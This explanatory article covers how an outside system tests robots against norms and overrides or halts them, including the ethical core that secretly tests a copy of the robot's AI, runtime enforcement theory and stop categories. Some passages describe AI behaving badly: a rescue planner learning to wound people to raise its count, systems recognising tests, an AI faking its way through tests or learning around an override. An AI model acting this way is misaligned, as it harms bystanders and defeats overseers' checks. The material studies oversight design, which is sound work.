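# Overriding or shutting down a robot that fails a norms test

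## What a norms test is and what its failure sets off

A norms test checks whether a robot's decisions follow stated legal, social or safety rules. It can take place in simulation or while the robot is working. In some proposed designs, a system outside the robot's own AI runs the test and takes control if the robot fails. The idea concerns robots that learn or plan for themselves, because their makers cannot list in advance everything they will do. It draws on machine ethics for the rules and on safety engineering for the takeover.

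In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz of Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory imagine a robot that searches an earthquake site for wounded people. Its goal is to report the location of as many of them as possible, and it can adapt its behaviour to improve its count. A healthy person adds nothing to the count unless the robot wounds them first, so it learns to wound people. Arnold and Scheutz note that existing planning systems can easily produce this kind of behaviour.

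Suppose a test in simulation reveals the habit before the robot has hurt anyone. The real robot is somewhere in the rubble, has done its job so far, and may be carrying a casualty. The outside system has to decide what to do and how fast. Switching the robot off is the obvious response but might make it drop the casualty, while a robot left on might break a passer-by's leg.

### Norms, overrides and safe states

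*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a particular context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and also demand that others follow it. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but taking milk in it is only a widespread preference because nobody insists on it. A value such as fairness or dignity covers more actions and settings than a norm does. Scheutz prefers the term "norm alignment" to "value alignment" because, he argues, machines have no values. His example, in Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), is that holding an open umbrella over one's head in a meeting breaks a norm without offending anyone's values.

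A norm is specific enough to test because it ties an instruction to an action and a context, so an examiner can compare the instruction with what a robot does. To test for "fairness", the examiner would first have to decide what fairness requires in that setting.

Even so, norms are hard to test. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms governed everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they collected applied to only one scene, so a test that gets the setting wrong will apply the wrong norms. People also demand some norms more strongly than others, from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". Norms can also conflict, as when a robot has to hurt a child with a broken leg to carry the child to a doctor. Knowing only that a robot violated a norm therefore settles little, because it also matters which norm it was and how much people mind.

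An override is any act by which an outside system blocks, changes or replaces the robot's own commands. A halt is an override that ends the robot's activity, whether or not it cuts the power. Blocking one command and letting the robot carry on is an override but not a halt. A safe state is a condition the robot can stay in without causing unacceptable harm, given its surroundings and its load. A wheeled robot with its motors off is in a safe state in an empty corridor but not on a level crossing. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override its output, and to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The provision does not define a safe state for a robot holding a person, so others must work that out.

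### Three kinds of check

A check can come well before, just before, or during a violation, and its timing determines how much the override still has to do.

The earliest check puts the AI in an invented situation and records what it chooses. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 550 simulated scenes in which a robot could reach an ordinary goal properly or improperly, such as by using the crosswalk or cutting straight across the road. The basic instructions did not mention the norm. Three AI models acting as planners (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since replaced by newer versions) reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. Compliance rose when the researchers named the general category of norm and rose further when they stated the exact rule, so the planners could often behave properly once prompted.

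A result like that describes how the AI tends to behave. No robot has done anything yet, so there is no particular movement to block, and the failure counts against the AI as a whole. Nobody could sensibly halt a robot for every failure, because the planners broke the norm about three times in four on these scenes, and the norms included turning off taps and washing used dishes.

A check before execution applies to an action the robot is about to take. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes one version, the roboticist Alan Winfield's consequence engine. The robot simulates the outcome of each possible next action and scores it for itself and for a nearby human: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision, 10 for a fall into a hole. Normally it picks an action that avoids a collision. If it predicts that the human is about to walk into the hole, it may collide with them on purpose,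 because a collision has a better score than a fall. In the experiments, small e-puck robots stood in for the humans. When an action fails such a check, the remedy can be as modest as vetoing it and letting the robot choose another.

Written rules can serve a similar purpose without a simulator. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote norms for a care robot in a rehabilitation centre as conditions with exceptions. If a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead, and if it has already done that, it asks what the patient would like. If the exercise has caused physical trouble, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one. They distinguish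 a monitor, which observes, from an enforcer, which corrects the robot's behaviour. They built an enforcer and ran it in simulation and on a real robot with negligible delay.

A plan can pass every check and still go wrong once the robot is moving, for example if a person walks in or a grip slips. Only a monitor that runs throughout execution can catch that. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared its own oversight layer with five alternatives over 1,000 randomised trials in simulation. The methods that filtered out bad actions beforehand did so equally well. When conditions drifted during execution, the paper's layer, which has a continuous monitor, scored 61.3% on detection and the others scored zero. The share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%.

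Qin and colleagues also adopt an older distinction from research on software agents, between blocking a forbidden action and penalising it afterwards. Software designers can often accept penalising an action afterwards, but a later penalty can't undo the physical effects of a robot dropping something or striking someone. By the time a monitor detects a violation, the override has to deal with a moving robot, and part of the harm may already have happened.

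### How the ethical core works

Arnold and Scheutz chose the earliest kind of check. Their proposal, the ethical core, tests a copy of the robot's AI in invented scenarios and takes over the real robot if the copy fails. The AI runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. The core runs beneath the virtual machine, next to the hardware, where the AI can't inspect or interfere with it. It only has to monitor the sensor signals and motor commands, and needs no information about how the AI works. The paper outlines the design, but most of the engineering is in their patent application, Scheutz and Arnold (2020), *Systems And Methods For Ensuring Safe, Norm-conforming And Ethical Behavior*.

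The robot works normally until the core starts a test, at a random time so that the AI cannot anticipate it. A human operator can also order a test over a radio band that the robot's sensors do not pick up. The core then synchronises a simulation with the robot's surroundings. It logs sensor signals and motor commands for a while, builds a scene from them or adapts a stored one, and compares the simulated sensors' readings with the real ones.

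Once the two match closely enough, the core copies the AI into a second virtual machine. The copy has the same learned weights and random number generators, so in the same circumstances it would do exactly what the original does. A pause during copying might reveal the test, so Scheutz and Arnold suggest copying each segment of memory only when the original writes to it. The original keeps working in the real world throughout.

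The core stages an ethically charged story inside the simulation. For a rescue robot, this might be a person in pain who asks for medication that the robot can fetch only by risking damage to itself. The core intercepts and logs every motor command the copy issues, and compares the copy's choices with the outcomes the test's author listed as expected or unacceptable. The copy passes or fails, or in some versions receives a score, with a probationary band between pass and fail. If the copy passes, the core shuts it down and the robot carries on until the next test.

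After a fail the core has two systems to stop. The copy has no body, so the core simply ends it. With the real robot the order of events matters:

1. The core brings its own small shutdown controller up to date with the current state of the sensors and motors.
2. When that controller is ready, the core freezes the AI's virtual machine. The AI cannot prevent this, because the freeze happens in a layer over which it has no control.
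3. The shutdown controller drives the motors until the robot is in a state in which it or a person can turn the power off.
4. The core saves the frozen AI, so that engineers can find out how it changed since the last test.

Arnold and Scheutz compare the second step to an autopilot and a human pilot passing control between them. The shutdown controller acts as a fallback controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify separately and takes over the motors when the main controller is out. In the patent application, the rescue robot is carrying a wounded person when it fails the test, and it puts the person down safely before shutting itself off. For a plane, the script is to land at a nearby airport. The core may also hand control to a human or load an earlier version of the AI that passed its tests.

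Setting an injured person down on broken ground is difficult for any robot, and Scheutz and Arnold want the override to do it without machine learning or planning components. They also suggest that the developers of the robot's AI write the shutdown script and, in some versions, the tests. Those developers know the machine best, but they may fail to foresee the same problems when writing the tests that they failed to foresee when building the AI.

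While the test runs, the robot is still working under an AI that may be about to fail. As a partial remedy, Scheutz and Arnold suggest putting the robot into a limited mode, or faking an intermittent sensor or motor fault to slow it down, though a faked motor fault is itself a disturbance if the robot is holding somebody. In another version, the core tests the original AI directly by feeding it simulated signals, and meanwhile controls the robot's body or puts it on standby. Scheutz and Arnold think this version suits tests that take no more than a second or two.

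The original patent application claimed the override on its own, meaning any takeover of an AI from beneath its virtual machine, for any reason. The United States granted the patent on 2 January 2024. In the granted version, Scheutz and Arnold's *Systems and methods for ensuring safe, norm-conforming and ethical behavior* (2024), the first claim combines the override with the test. A new claim covers a process the paper does not describe, in which the system captures a real command, has the copy try it in simulation, and lets the robot execute it only if the trial goes well. The patent therefore covers vetoing a single command as well as removing the AI.

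### Why an emergency button may come too late

Arnold and Scheutz were responding to proposals for a "big red button" that lets a human interrupt an AI or divert it into a simulated world. Work on such buttons, including safe interruptibility and the off-switch game, mostly concerns how to keep a learning system from resisting the interruption. Arnold and Scheutz assume for the sake of argument that this work succeeds, but they object that the proposals don't explain how an operator would know when to press the button. If the operator waits until harm is under way, the button can't prevent the damage already done. If the operator is supposed to press it beforehand, something has to detect the coming violation, so a test is needed anyway. They would keep the button as "just one form of back-up".

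Some failures never look like an emergency. Volkswagen's engineers found a way to recognise an emissions test and reduce the engine's pollution while it lasted, and no bystander would have had reason to press a stop button. The paper's other case is a self-driving car that "unlearns" how to recognise pedestrians waiting at junctions, because recognising them forced it to slow down. An observer would notice nothing wrong until a pedestrian stepped into the road.

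This argument seems right about the trigger, but it doesn't support halting the robot. The ethical core also ends in a shutdown, and a shutdown that makes the robot drop the casualty is no better for coming early. The test may also come too late. It catches the rescue robot only if the scenario generator produces a healthy bystander before the robot meets one at the earthquake site, and Arnold and Scheutz write only that the robot would "likely" be caught.

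They also concede that passing a test does not guarantee that the robot is still ethical. A pass is meaningful only if the scenario is close to what the robot will really face and poses a difficulty of the same logical form, which they consider harder to achieve than hiding the test from the AI. They do not yet have a way to grade a robot's responsibility when it only abets a violation or lets one happen nearby, or to judge harm that takes years to appear. They would rather rely on verification than on the core. In verification, designers give the AI explicit principles and rules from which an outsider can predict its behaviour, and the core is meant for systems that won't be built that way.

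One of the paper's supporting arguments looks weaker than the paper suggests. It claims that an AI could hardly fake its way through the tests, because generating a dilemma together with its solution is computationally easy, but finding the solution is hard, however intelligent the system. The paper doesn't prove this. If it is true, a well-behaved AI might also fail a test only because the puzzle was difficult.

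Nobody appears to have built and tested the whole design. Arnold and Scheutz call it a preliminary model and report no experiment. A patent does not require a working machine, and in 2024 Tufts Now still described what using the system "would involve". Scheutz's laboratory has continued to work on testing. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) built a set of cases to test whether language models can use the norms of a situation to work out what a speaker is referring to. Other groups have built parts of such a system. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe a separate ethical layer that uses a simulation to moderate a robot's actions, and they observe that earlier systems of this kind, where implemented, were generally only first proofs of principle. Until someone tests the full sequence on a physical robot, from failed test through takeover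 to a machine safely at rest, evidence about the later steps has to come from robot arms, vehicles and aircraft that already have some kind of override.

### What a failed test leaves to decide

The rescue robot's copy has just wounded a simulated bystander. The robot's designers should have settled several questions before it left the depot, and the answers depend on one another. The override's powers limit the states it can bring the robot to. Reaching such a state takes time, and the time available limits how long the system can wait to be sure before it acts.

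1. What may the outside system do: only block commands, or also drive the motors itself and cut the power?
2. In what state should the robot stop, if it is on a staircase or has a person in its arms?
3. How quickly must the override act to finish before the harm occurs?
4. How sure must it be, given that halting a sound rescue robot may also cost a life?
5. Will the override still work if the fault behind the bad decisions has also disabled the computer or the sensors it depends on?
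6. Who may trigger it, and who may put the robot back to work afterwards?
7. What keeps an intruder from using it, and the robot's own learning from finding a way around it?
8. How can engineers test the override itself before anyone relies on it?

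## Choosing the override's powers

Before deployment, the rescue robot's designers have to decide what the outside system may do to it, from sending a warning to cutting the electricity. Stronger powers leave less to the robot's own AI, but they don't always prevent more harm. Cutting the electricity, for example, could make the robot drop the casualty.

### From a warning to a power cut

A warning isn't strictly an override, because it changes none of the robot's commands. The outside system alerts a person or the robot's planner that something is wrong. This can prevent harm that develops slowly enough for someone to respond, such as a delivery robot heading for the wrong ward. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, point out that an alarm can't prevent unsafe behaviour unless some component has the authority to intervene. Frequent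 false warnings also do harm, because staff stop reading them.

An override that vetoes one action blocks a single command and leaves the robot to choose another. This suits actions with a clear beginning, such as entering a room or giving an injection, and it adds little risk if the robot doesn't need to perform the action. But if a robot has already lifted a patient, vetoing the command to lower them leaves the patient in the air.

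Limiting a robot's speed or force doesn't change which actions it chooses, but it reduces the damage a bad choice can do. Gao and colleagues describe two versions from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work alongside people. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot stays far enough from people that it has time to react and stop before reaching them. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but its mechanical design or its controller keeps the contact gentle. Neither version prevents harm that doesn't depend on speed or force, such as handing someone the wrong pills. A force limit low enough to protect a bystander's ribs may also leave the robot too weak to hold a casualty.

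To replace an action, the outside system supplies a different command. Sometimes a small correction is enough, and control barrier functions are one mathematical way to find the smallest one. The outside system has to choose a good alternative, and it may choose a bad one. Gao and colleagues warn that averaging two distinct motions can produce an invalid one. For example, if a robot could pass a person on the left or on the right, the average of the two routes would take it into the person.

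The outside system can also disconnect the AI and let a fallback controller run the motors. This protects people when every command from the AI is suspect. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture when a verified backup can replace a more capable controller. According to Gao and colleagues, a safe switch requires a known set of states from which the backup can recover, enough time to detect the problem and change over, and a rule for handing control back to the AI. The backup usually has less information about the task than the AI had, and a failed handover is itself a hazard.

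A halt prevents whatever the robot would have done next, including things nobody anticipated, so it is useful when the override can detect that something is wrong but not what. But a halt can't cancel the robot's momentum, and freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall. Cutting the power doesn't depend on the AI, so it can work even when the AI's computer has crashed. However, the robot also loses its balance and grip unless mechanical brakes hold its joints.

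### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studying untrusted software worked out what powers like these can achieve in principle. In their field, runtime enforcement, a monitor watches a running program and steps in before the program breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider analysed monitors whose only power is to end the program. Such a monitor checks each step just before the program takes it, with no information about the future or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

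Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. Let P(τ) mean that the run τ obeys the rule. The rule is a safety property if it meets two conditions:

- No continuation σ can repair a violation: ¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every finite run τ.
- Every run that breaks the rule has already broken it after some finite number of steps.

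A security policy might forbid a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and it ends the program if it then tries to send a message. A hospital could likewise forbid a robot to enter the kitchen after handling soiled linen.

Norms of fairness often don't have this form. For example, a norm might forbid a care robot from answering a call more slowly than it would have if the patient had been younger. Checking that norm requires comparing what the robot did with a run that never took place. Schneider makes the same point about information leaks, which an observer can establish only by comparing a program's possible runs. The ethical core could check such norms better than an ordinary monitor, because it could run its copy of the AI twice and change only the patient's age.

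Another weakness of prohibitions is that a monitor stricter than the original rule still enforces it, because forbidding more never breaks a prohibition. Schneider takes this to its limit with a policy that permits no runs at all. Similarly, a robot that never leaves its charger obeys every prohibition without helping anyone.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave the monitor more powers. They compared four abstract machines, or automata, that read a program's actions one at a time:

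- A truncation automaton either passes an action on or ends the program, like Schneider's monitors.
- A suppression automaton can also drop one action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can end the program or add actions of its own, but cannot drop an action and carry on.
- An edit automaton can both drop and add actions, so it can replace one with another.

Ligatti and colleagues want a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the meaning of a run that already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that ignores the program and always outputs the same harmless routine is sound, though almost useless.

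The first result assumes that the program may attempt any actions in any order, and that the monitor must let through each action of an obedient run before it examines the next. Under these assumptions, all four automata enforce exactly the safety properties, so the extra powers don't let a monitor enforce anything more. This is because a monitor that alters a run that looks bad so far can't undo the alteration if later actions would have put the run right.

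The powers begin to differ once designers know something about what the program will do. Ligatti and colleagues imagine a program that acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and then releases it. A new rule allows only one use. A truncation automaton can only end the program at the second use, which leaves the resource unreleased. A suppression automaton skips the second use and lets the program release the resource. An insertion automaton inserts a release and then ends the program.

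A rescue robot may be carrying a casualty when the override acts. Truncation, which halts the robot, would leave the person in its arms. Suppression, which blocks only selected actions, works if the AI will go on to put the person down. Scheutz and Arnold's shutdown controller relies on insertion, adding the lowering movement itself before the robot shuts off.

By this strict standard, insertion automata can enforce everything that suppression automata can, and more. Ligatti and colleagues also consider a looser standard, which lets the monitor change an obedient run as long as the result is equivalent. Under the looser standard, each kind can enforce some rules that the other can't. Their example for insertion is a San Francisco cable car, whose passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, an insertion automaton can add that step,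 because it does no harm if the passenger shows it again later. A suppression automaton can't add anything, so it can't enforce the rule.

Their example for suppression is a computer that requires an authenticated login. A suppression automaton drops any unauthenticated attempt and waits for a proper one in case it follows. An insertion automaton can't safely add a proper login, because the user may be about to make one, and two logins are not equivalent to one on this system. An edit automaton can handle both examples.

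An override can safely add only actions that are harmless for the robot to repeat. For example, it can add a spoken announcement before the robot enters a bedroom, but it shouldn't add a dose of medicine, because the robot may be about to give that dose anyway.

### Why the robot can't wait for a verdict

Software can often wait while a monitor decides whether to allow an action, but a robot in mid-stride keeps falling forward. In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) studied programs that continuously read inputs, compute a response and send it out. Earlier enforcers blocked the program or stored its actions until it was safe to release them. Pinisetty and colleagues rule out both methods because a program that interacts continuously with its surroundings can't stop or delay its responses.

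Pinisetty and colleagues require their enforcer to be sound and transparent. It must also produce exactly one event for each event it receives, in the same cycle, so it can't delay, drop or add any. It can't undo what it has already released. It must correct the inputs before the program receives them, then correct the outputs the program computes from them. The enforcer can therefore only edit the current event. Pinisetty and colleagues implemented such enforcers and measured only a small increase in running time.

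The example rule has two inputs, A and B, and one output, R. B must never occur with either A or R. On a robot, A could stand for "area clear", B for "person within reach" and R for "move the arm". If the sensors report A and B at once, the enforcer has to change the report. It can satisfy the rule either by keeping B and cancelling any arm movement or by deleting B and letting the arm move, because the formal definition allows any permitted combination. On a real robot, deleting B would remove a person from the robot's model of the room, so designers have to specify which correction is safe.

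In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), the enforcer may suppress, delay or insert a system's outputs, as long as everything released so far obeys the rule at every moment. Delay is suitable only for some commands. Opening a gripper a second late may do no harm if the arm keeps holding its load, but a balance correction is useless if it arrives a second late.

When no command arrives, a motor may hold its position, coast or repeat the last instruction, depending on the hardware. An override that refuses a motor command is in effect replacing it with the hardware's default, so the designers need to know what that default is.

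### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, an override with the power to suppress the robot's actions. It sits between the controller that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it blocks lethal action that would break the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within set bounds.

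Each rule is a constraint with a logical formula, a description in words and a flag that shows whether it is active, which an operator's override can change. A constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works through four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is identified" and "the target is near a cultural landmark".
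2. It compares these statements with every active prohibition. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation that requires the attack, and blocks the attack if it finds none.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does the least collateral damage, and blocks the attack if even that damage is too great for the target's military importance.

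Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one mission, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery is inside a zone where the aircraft may attack, and the aircraft's controller generates an attack command. Because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, an attack there is prohibited. The governor suppresses the command and sends the reason to the planning system, and the aircraft continues its mission.

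In another mission, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition rules out every attack, and an obligation to engage convoys applies. The governor rejects release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building and selects one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. This goes beyond suppression because the governor changes how the aircraft carries out the attack.

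Suppression works well at the cemetery because the aircraft can hold its fire and fly on. Few of a care robot's actions have such a harmless alternative. The obligation only adds a second condition for firing, so an attack needs a positive reason as well as the absence of a prohibition. The governor examines only the attacks that the controller proposes, so it can't make the aircraft carry out a duty that the controller has omitted. The check also relies on the sensors to tell combatants from civilians, which Arkin's team describe as a major assumption.

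### A robot that steps in

Winfield's consequence engine also addresses the harm that a robot allows by doing nothing. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) give the robot four options as a person walks towards the hole. If the robot stands still, turns left or drives straight ahead, the person falls in. The person stays out only if the robot turns right, into a collision. Halting the robot is therefore among the worst options for the person.

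The robot protects itself unless its choice affects the person's safety, in which case it picks the outcome least dangerous to the person. The engine repeats the calculation every half second, which is enough time to simulate about 30 actions, each 10 seconds ahead.

Winfield and colleagues tested this rule in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The hole, 60 centimetres square, existed only in software. The robot that stood in for the human couldn't sense the hole and drove straight towards it, but it would swerve to avoid a collision. In every run, the rescuer left its route, came close enough to make the other robot swerve away from the hole, and then carried on to its own goal.

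The researchers then added a second proxy human at the same distance from the hole. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs. The rescuer saved one proxy in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14 (42%), even though it clearly had time to save one. The videos showed what Winfield calls dithering. The rescuer set off towards one proxy, detected the danger to the other almost at once and changed direction, losing so much time that it saved neither.

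The team had given the robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write one. The engine made a new decision every half second and was not bound by its last one. When the robot did save someone, it was often because small differences in position and timing had led it to detect one danger first. Even a crude rule to finish the rescue already under way would probably have prevented many of the 14 failures. An override that can replace actions needs a rule of this kind, because switching between two acceptable responses can be worse than sticking to either.

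An account on Robohub describes the consequence engine as a governor that only inhibits bad actions and never specifies what the robot should do. That description doesn't fully fit the rescues, because an engine that rules out everything except intercepting the human in effect selects the interception. The experimental version also contained a term that drew the robot towards anyone in danger, and Winfield and colleagues report that the robot reacted significantly faster as a result.

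This approach works only if the actions the engine simulates include a rescue. A later version ran on Nao humanoid robots and, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), evaluated only a sample of the possible actions. If the sample leaves out the one action that would save somebody, the engine can't recommend it.

### Why stopping can't enforce a duty to act

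Suppose the norm is "bring the patient their medicine". Until the robot delivers the medicine, it could still do so later, so a monitor can never establish that the robot has broken the norm. A monitor that can only end the run therefore never has grounds to act. Computer scientists call such a norm a liveness property, meaning that any unfinished run can still go on to satisfy it. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except serve that customer, but the seller can still do nothing.

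Adding a deadline makes the violation detectable but doesn't let a halt prevent it. "Bring the medicine by noon" is a safety property, because once noon passes without a delivery, the robot has permanently broken the rule. But as Schneider points out, a monitor that can stop a program can't stop time, so halting the robot at 11:59 guarantees the violation. If the rule counted the robot's own steps instead of minutes, halting it one step before the limit would ensure that it never broke the rule, but the patient would still have no medicine.

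An override that can insert actions could in principle deliver the medicine itself, but it would need data on where the medicine is, which patient needs it and how to get there. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't insert an action if it lacks the data the action requires, and a simple fallback controller would lack nearly all of it. An override that had the data would be a second robot AI and would need as much testing as the first.

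A simpler remedy is to estimate how long the delivery will take and warn a nurse while there is still time to bring the medicine by hand, which achieves more for this norm than cutting the power.

Violations can also create duties. A robot that has knocked someone over ought to call for help, and a complete halt could prevent the call. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) built a "normative supervisor" whose logic can express such duties. They argue that linear temporal logic, a common language for safety rules, can't express them properly. They tested the supervisor on a program that had learned to play Pac-Man. One set of norms, the "vegan" one, forbade Pac-Man to eat ghosts. The supervisor changed the program's move only when the move broke a norm, and when every available move broke one, it chose the least bad one.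 It also recorded each violation, and the researchers used the records to write further norms.

### One gate for plans and one for motor commands

An override needs different information to stop a robot from delivering the wrong medicine than to stop its swinging arm, and it must act at a different speed. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes two checkpoints for robots that run on large pretrained models. A decision gate examines each plan and blocks it if it is unsafe or inappropriate, then requests a new plan or asks the user what they meant. An action gate examines each command on its way to the motors and adjusts or blocks any that would exceed a physical limit.

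Neither gate can replace the other. A filter on motor commands can prevent a collision, but it can't detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation. A language model that evaluates plans may detect that danger but is too slow to prevent collisions. Gao and colleagues describe RoboGuard, an existing plan checker that shows how a decision gate might work. It turns the general rule "do not harm anyone" into a ban on entering the area where a person is standing, and rejects plans that lead there.

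Kim and colleagues give the action gate final authority over commands because only it can respond in time when an approved plan goes wrong during execution. Every command must pass through it, regardless of which model wrote the plan or what mistake the decision gate made. It only enforces limits on things like force, joint angles and distance, so engineers can verify it separately from the models above it.

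The two gates can interfere with each other. Schneider showed that monitors used together enforce all their rules at once, which is convenient in software. On a robot, each gate may add its own safety margin until no useful movement is left. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop with the pan still in its hand.

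Kim and colleagues propose that the gates cooperate instead. To account for the danger of a burn, the monitoring system increases the distance that the robot must keep from the child, for instance from the 0.3 metres that would prevent a collision to 1 metre. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can guarantee that distance. The robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down further away. This thought experiment shows how limiting the robot's actions can prevent harm that halting it would prolong.

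The action gate has final authority only over movement. A robot can hand the wrong patient a cup of pills without exceeding any limit on speed, force or distance, and if the decision gate approves that plan, nothing below it will stop the robot. The decision gate may well approve the plan if the gate is a large model that shares training data with the planner. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such models can fail in the same way at the same time.

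Letting the lower gate win every dispute can also be a mistake. A gate that forbade all contact with people would have blocked the deliberate collision in Winfield's example. A reasonable compromise lets the decision gate tighten the action gate's limits, as with the pan, but loosen them only up to a fixed bound, which should permit a gentle push but not a dangerous blow. Some rescues would still fail because the robot couldn't push hard enough, but a mistaken or compromised decision gate could never loosen the limits enough to allow a dangerous blow.

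### Matching the power to the violation

Designers have to weigh how bad the expected harm is, how soon it will happen, how certain the test result is, and what harm the override itself may do. The best choice is usually the mildest power that will work in time. When the evidence is weak and time is short, a power whose effects are easy to reverse is preferable. For example, slowing down is easier to reverse than dropping a load.

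After a failure in simulation there is no real command to refuse, so the rescue robot's override could start by limiting speed and force, as far as the grip on the casualty allows, before the takeover and the halt. For robots that work near people, these are reasonable starting points:

| Power | Severity of the expected harm | Certainty needed | Urgency | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Minor, or serious but slow to develop | Low | A person has time to respond | The medicine round is running late |
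| Refuse one action | Minor to serious | Moderate; higher if the action is part of a duty | The action has not begun | The robot is about to enter an occupied bathroom |
| Limit speed or force | Serious injury through contact | Low, if the robot can still hold its load | Seconds, or while a test continues | A child runs into the room |
| Replace an action | Serious, with a safer action available | High, about the new action as well as the old one | The next command is due | The robot must carry a hot pan by another route |
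| Take over the motors | Severe, with all the AI's commands suspect | High | The fallback controller can still reach a safe state | The AI fails its norms test while the robot holds a casualty |
| Halt | Severe | Moderate if the robot is stable and empty-handed, otherwise high | Immediate | A wheeled robot drives towards a crowd |
| Cut power | Severe, with milder powers unavailable or already failed | High, unless the robot is stable without power | Immediate | An arm keeps swinging after the command to halt |

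## Choosing the state in which the robot stops

A halted robot ends up in some place and posture, perhaps holding something. Designers have to choose that end state in advance and decide what happens to the motors' power, which factory engineers usually consider first.

### Stop categories on a robot arm

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Suppose a robot arm bolted to a factory floor is swinging a metal casting onto a pallet when someone steps too close.

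- A category 0 stop cuts the motors' power at once. Mechanical brakes clamp the joints, but nothing steers the arm while it slows, so it may leave its planned path. If the gripper needs power to hold on, as an electromagnet does, the casting drops.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm under control and cuts the power once the arm is still. The brakes then hold the joints.
- A category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors go on holding the arm and the casting where they are.

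A category 2 stop suits a short interruption because the motors stay powered and the arm can resume work immediately. However, a fault in the controller could set the arm moving again. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, so an emergency stop ends with the motors unpowered.

A category 1 stop needs a working controller while the arm slows down, and the distance the arm covers in that time affects how early the override must act. If the main controller may be faulty, a fallback controller can do the braking. If the fallback fails too, a category 0 stop is usually tolerable, because an arm bolted to the floor can't topple over.

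### Why a humanoid falls when the power goes off

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, which takes power. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls this "actively controlled stability" and notes that such a robot "could become unstable in the absence of power".

A simple model shows how quickly it falls. Treat the robot as a rigid pole on limp ankles, with its centre of mass at height h above them. If it starts at rest with a small lean θ₀, the lean grows as

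θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/T), where T = √(h/g)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For h = 0.9 metres, T is about 0.3 seconds. A lean of 2° then passes 20° in roughly 0.9 seconds. A real robot's knees would probably fold as well and bring it down sooner.

Brakes on every joint would help a legged robot less than they help the arm. They would lock the robot in its current pose. It would stay upright only if its centre of mass was above its feet, and in mid-stride it often isn't.

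A category 0 stop makes a standing humanoid fall. A category 2 stop lets it stand still for as long as the battery and the balance controller work. A category 1 stop is safe only if the robot first gets into a posture that needs no power, such as sitting or kneeling, so the stop has to include a movement that may take several seconds.

Experience with wheeled warehouse robots doesn't solve this problem for humanoids. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, gave two reasons at the Automate trade fair in 2025 (Tech Briefs, 2025). Humanoids have to balance, and their job is to touch and carry things, whereas wheeled robots keep people safe mainly by avoiding contact and stopping when someone comes near. Wise said that the industry lacked even a basic red button to stop a humanoid, and that "zero" humanoids could share a space safely with people.

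### How Agility changed Digit's stop

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the safety history of Digit, the company's humanoid robot, which moves bins in warehouses and factories. Up to the third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop button.

Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. This created a new hazard, because Digit fell over if it had trouble communicating with the controller. A lost connection had the same result as cutting the power, even though the robot may have done nothing wrong.

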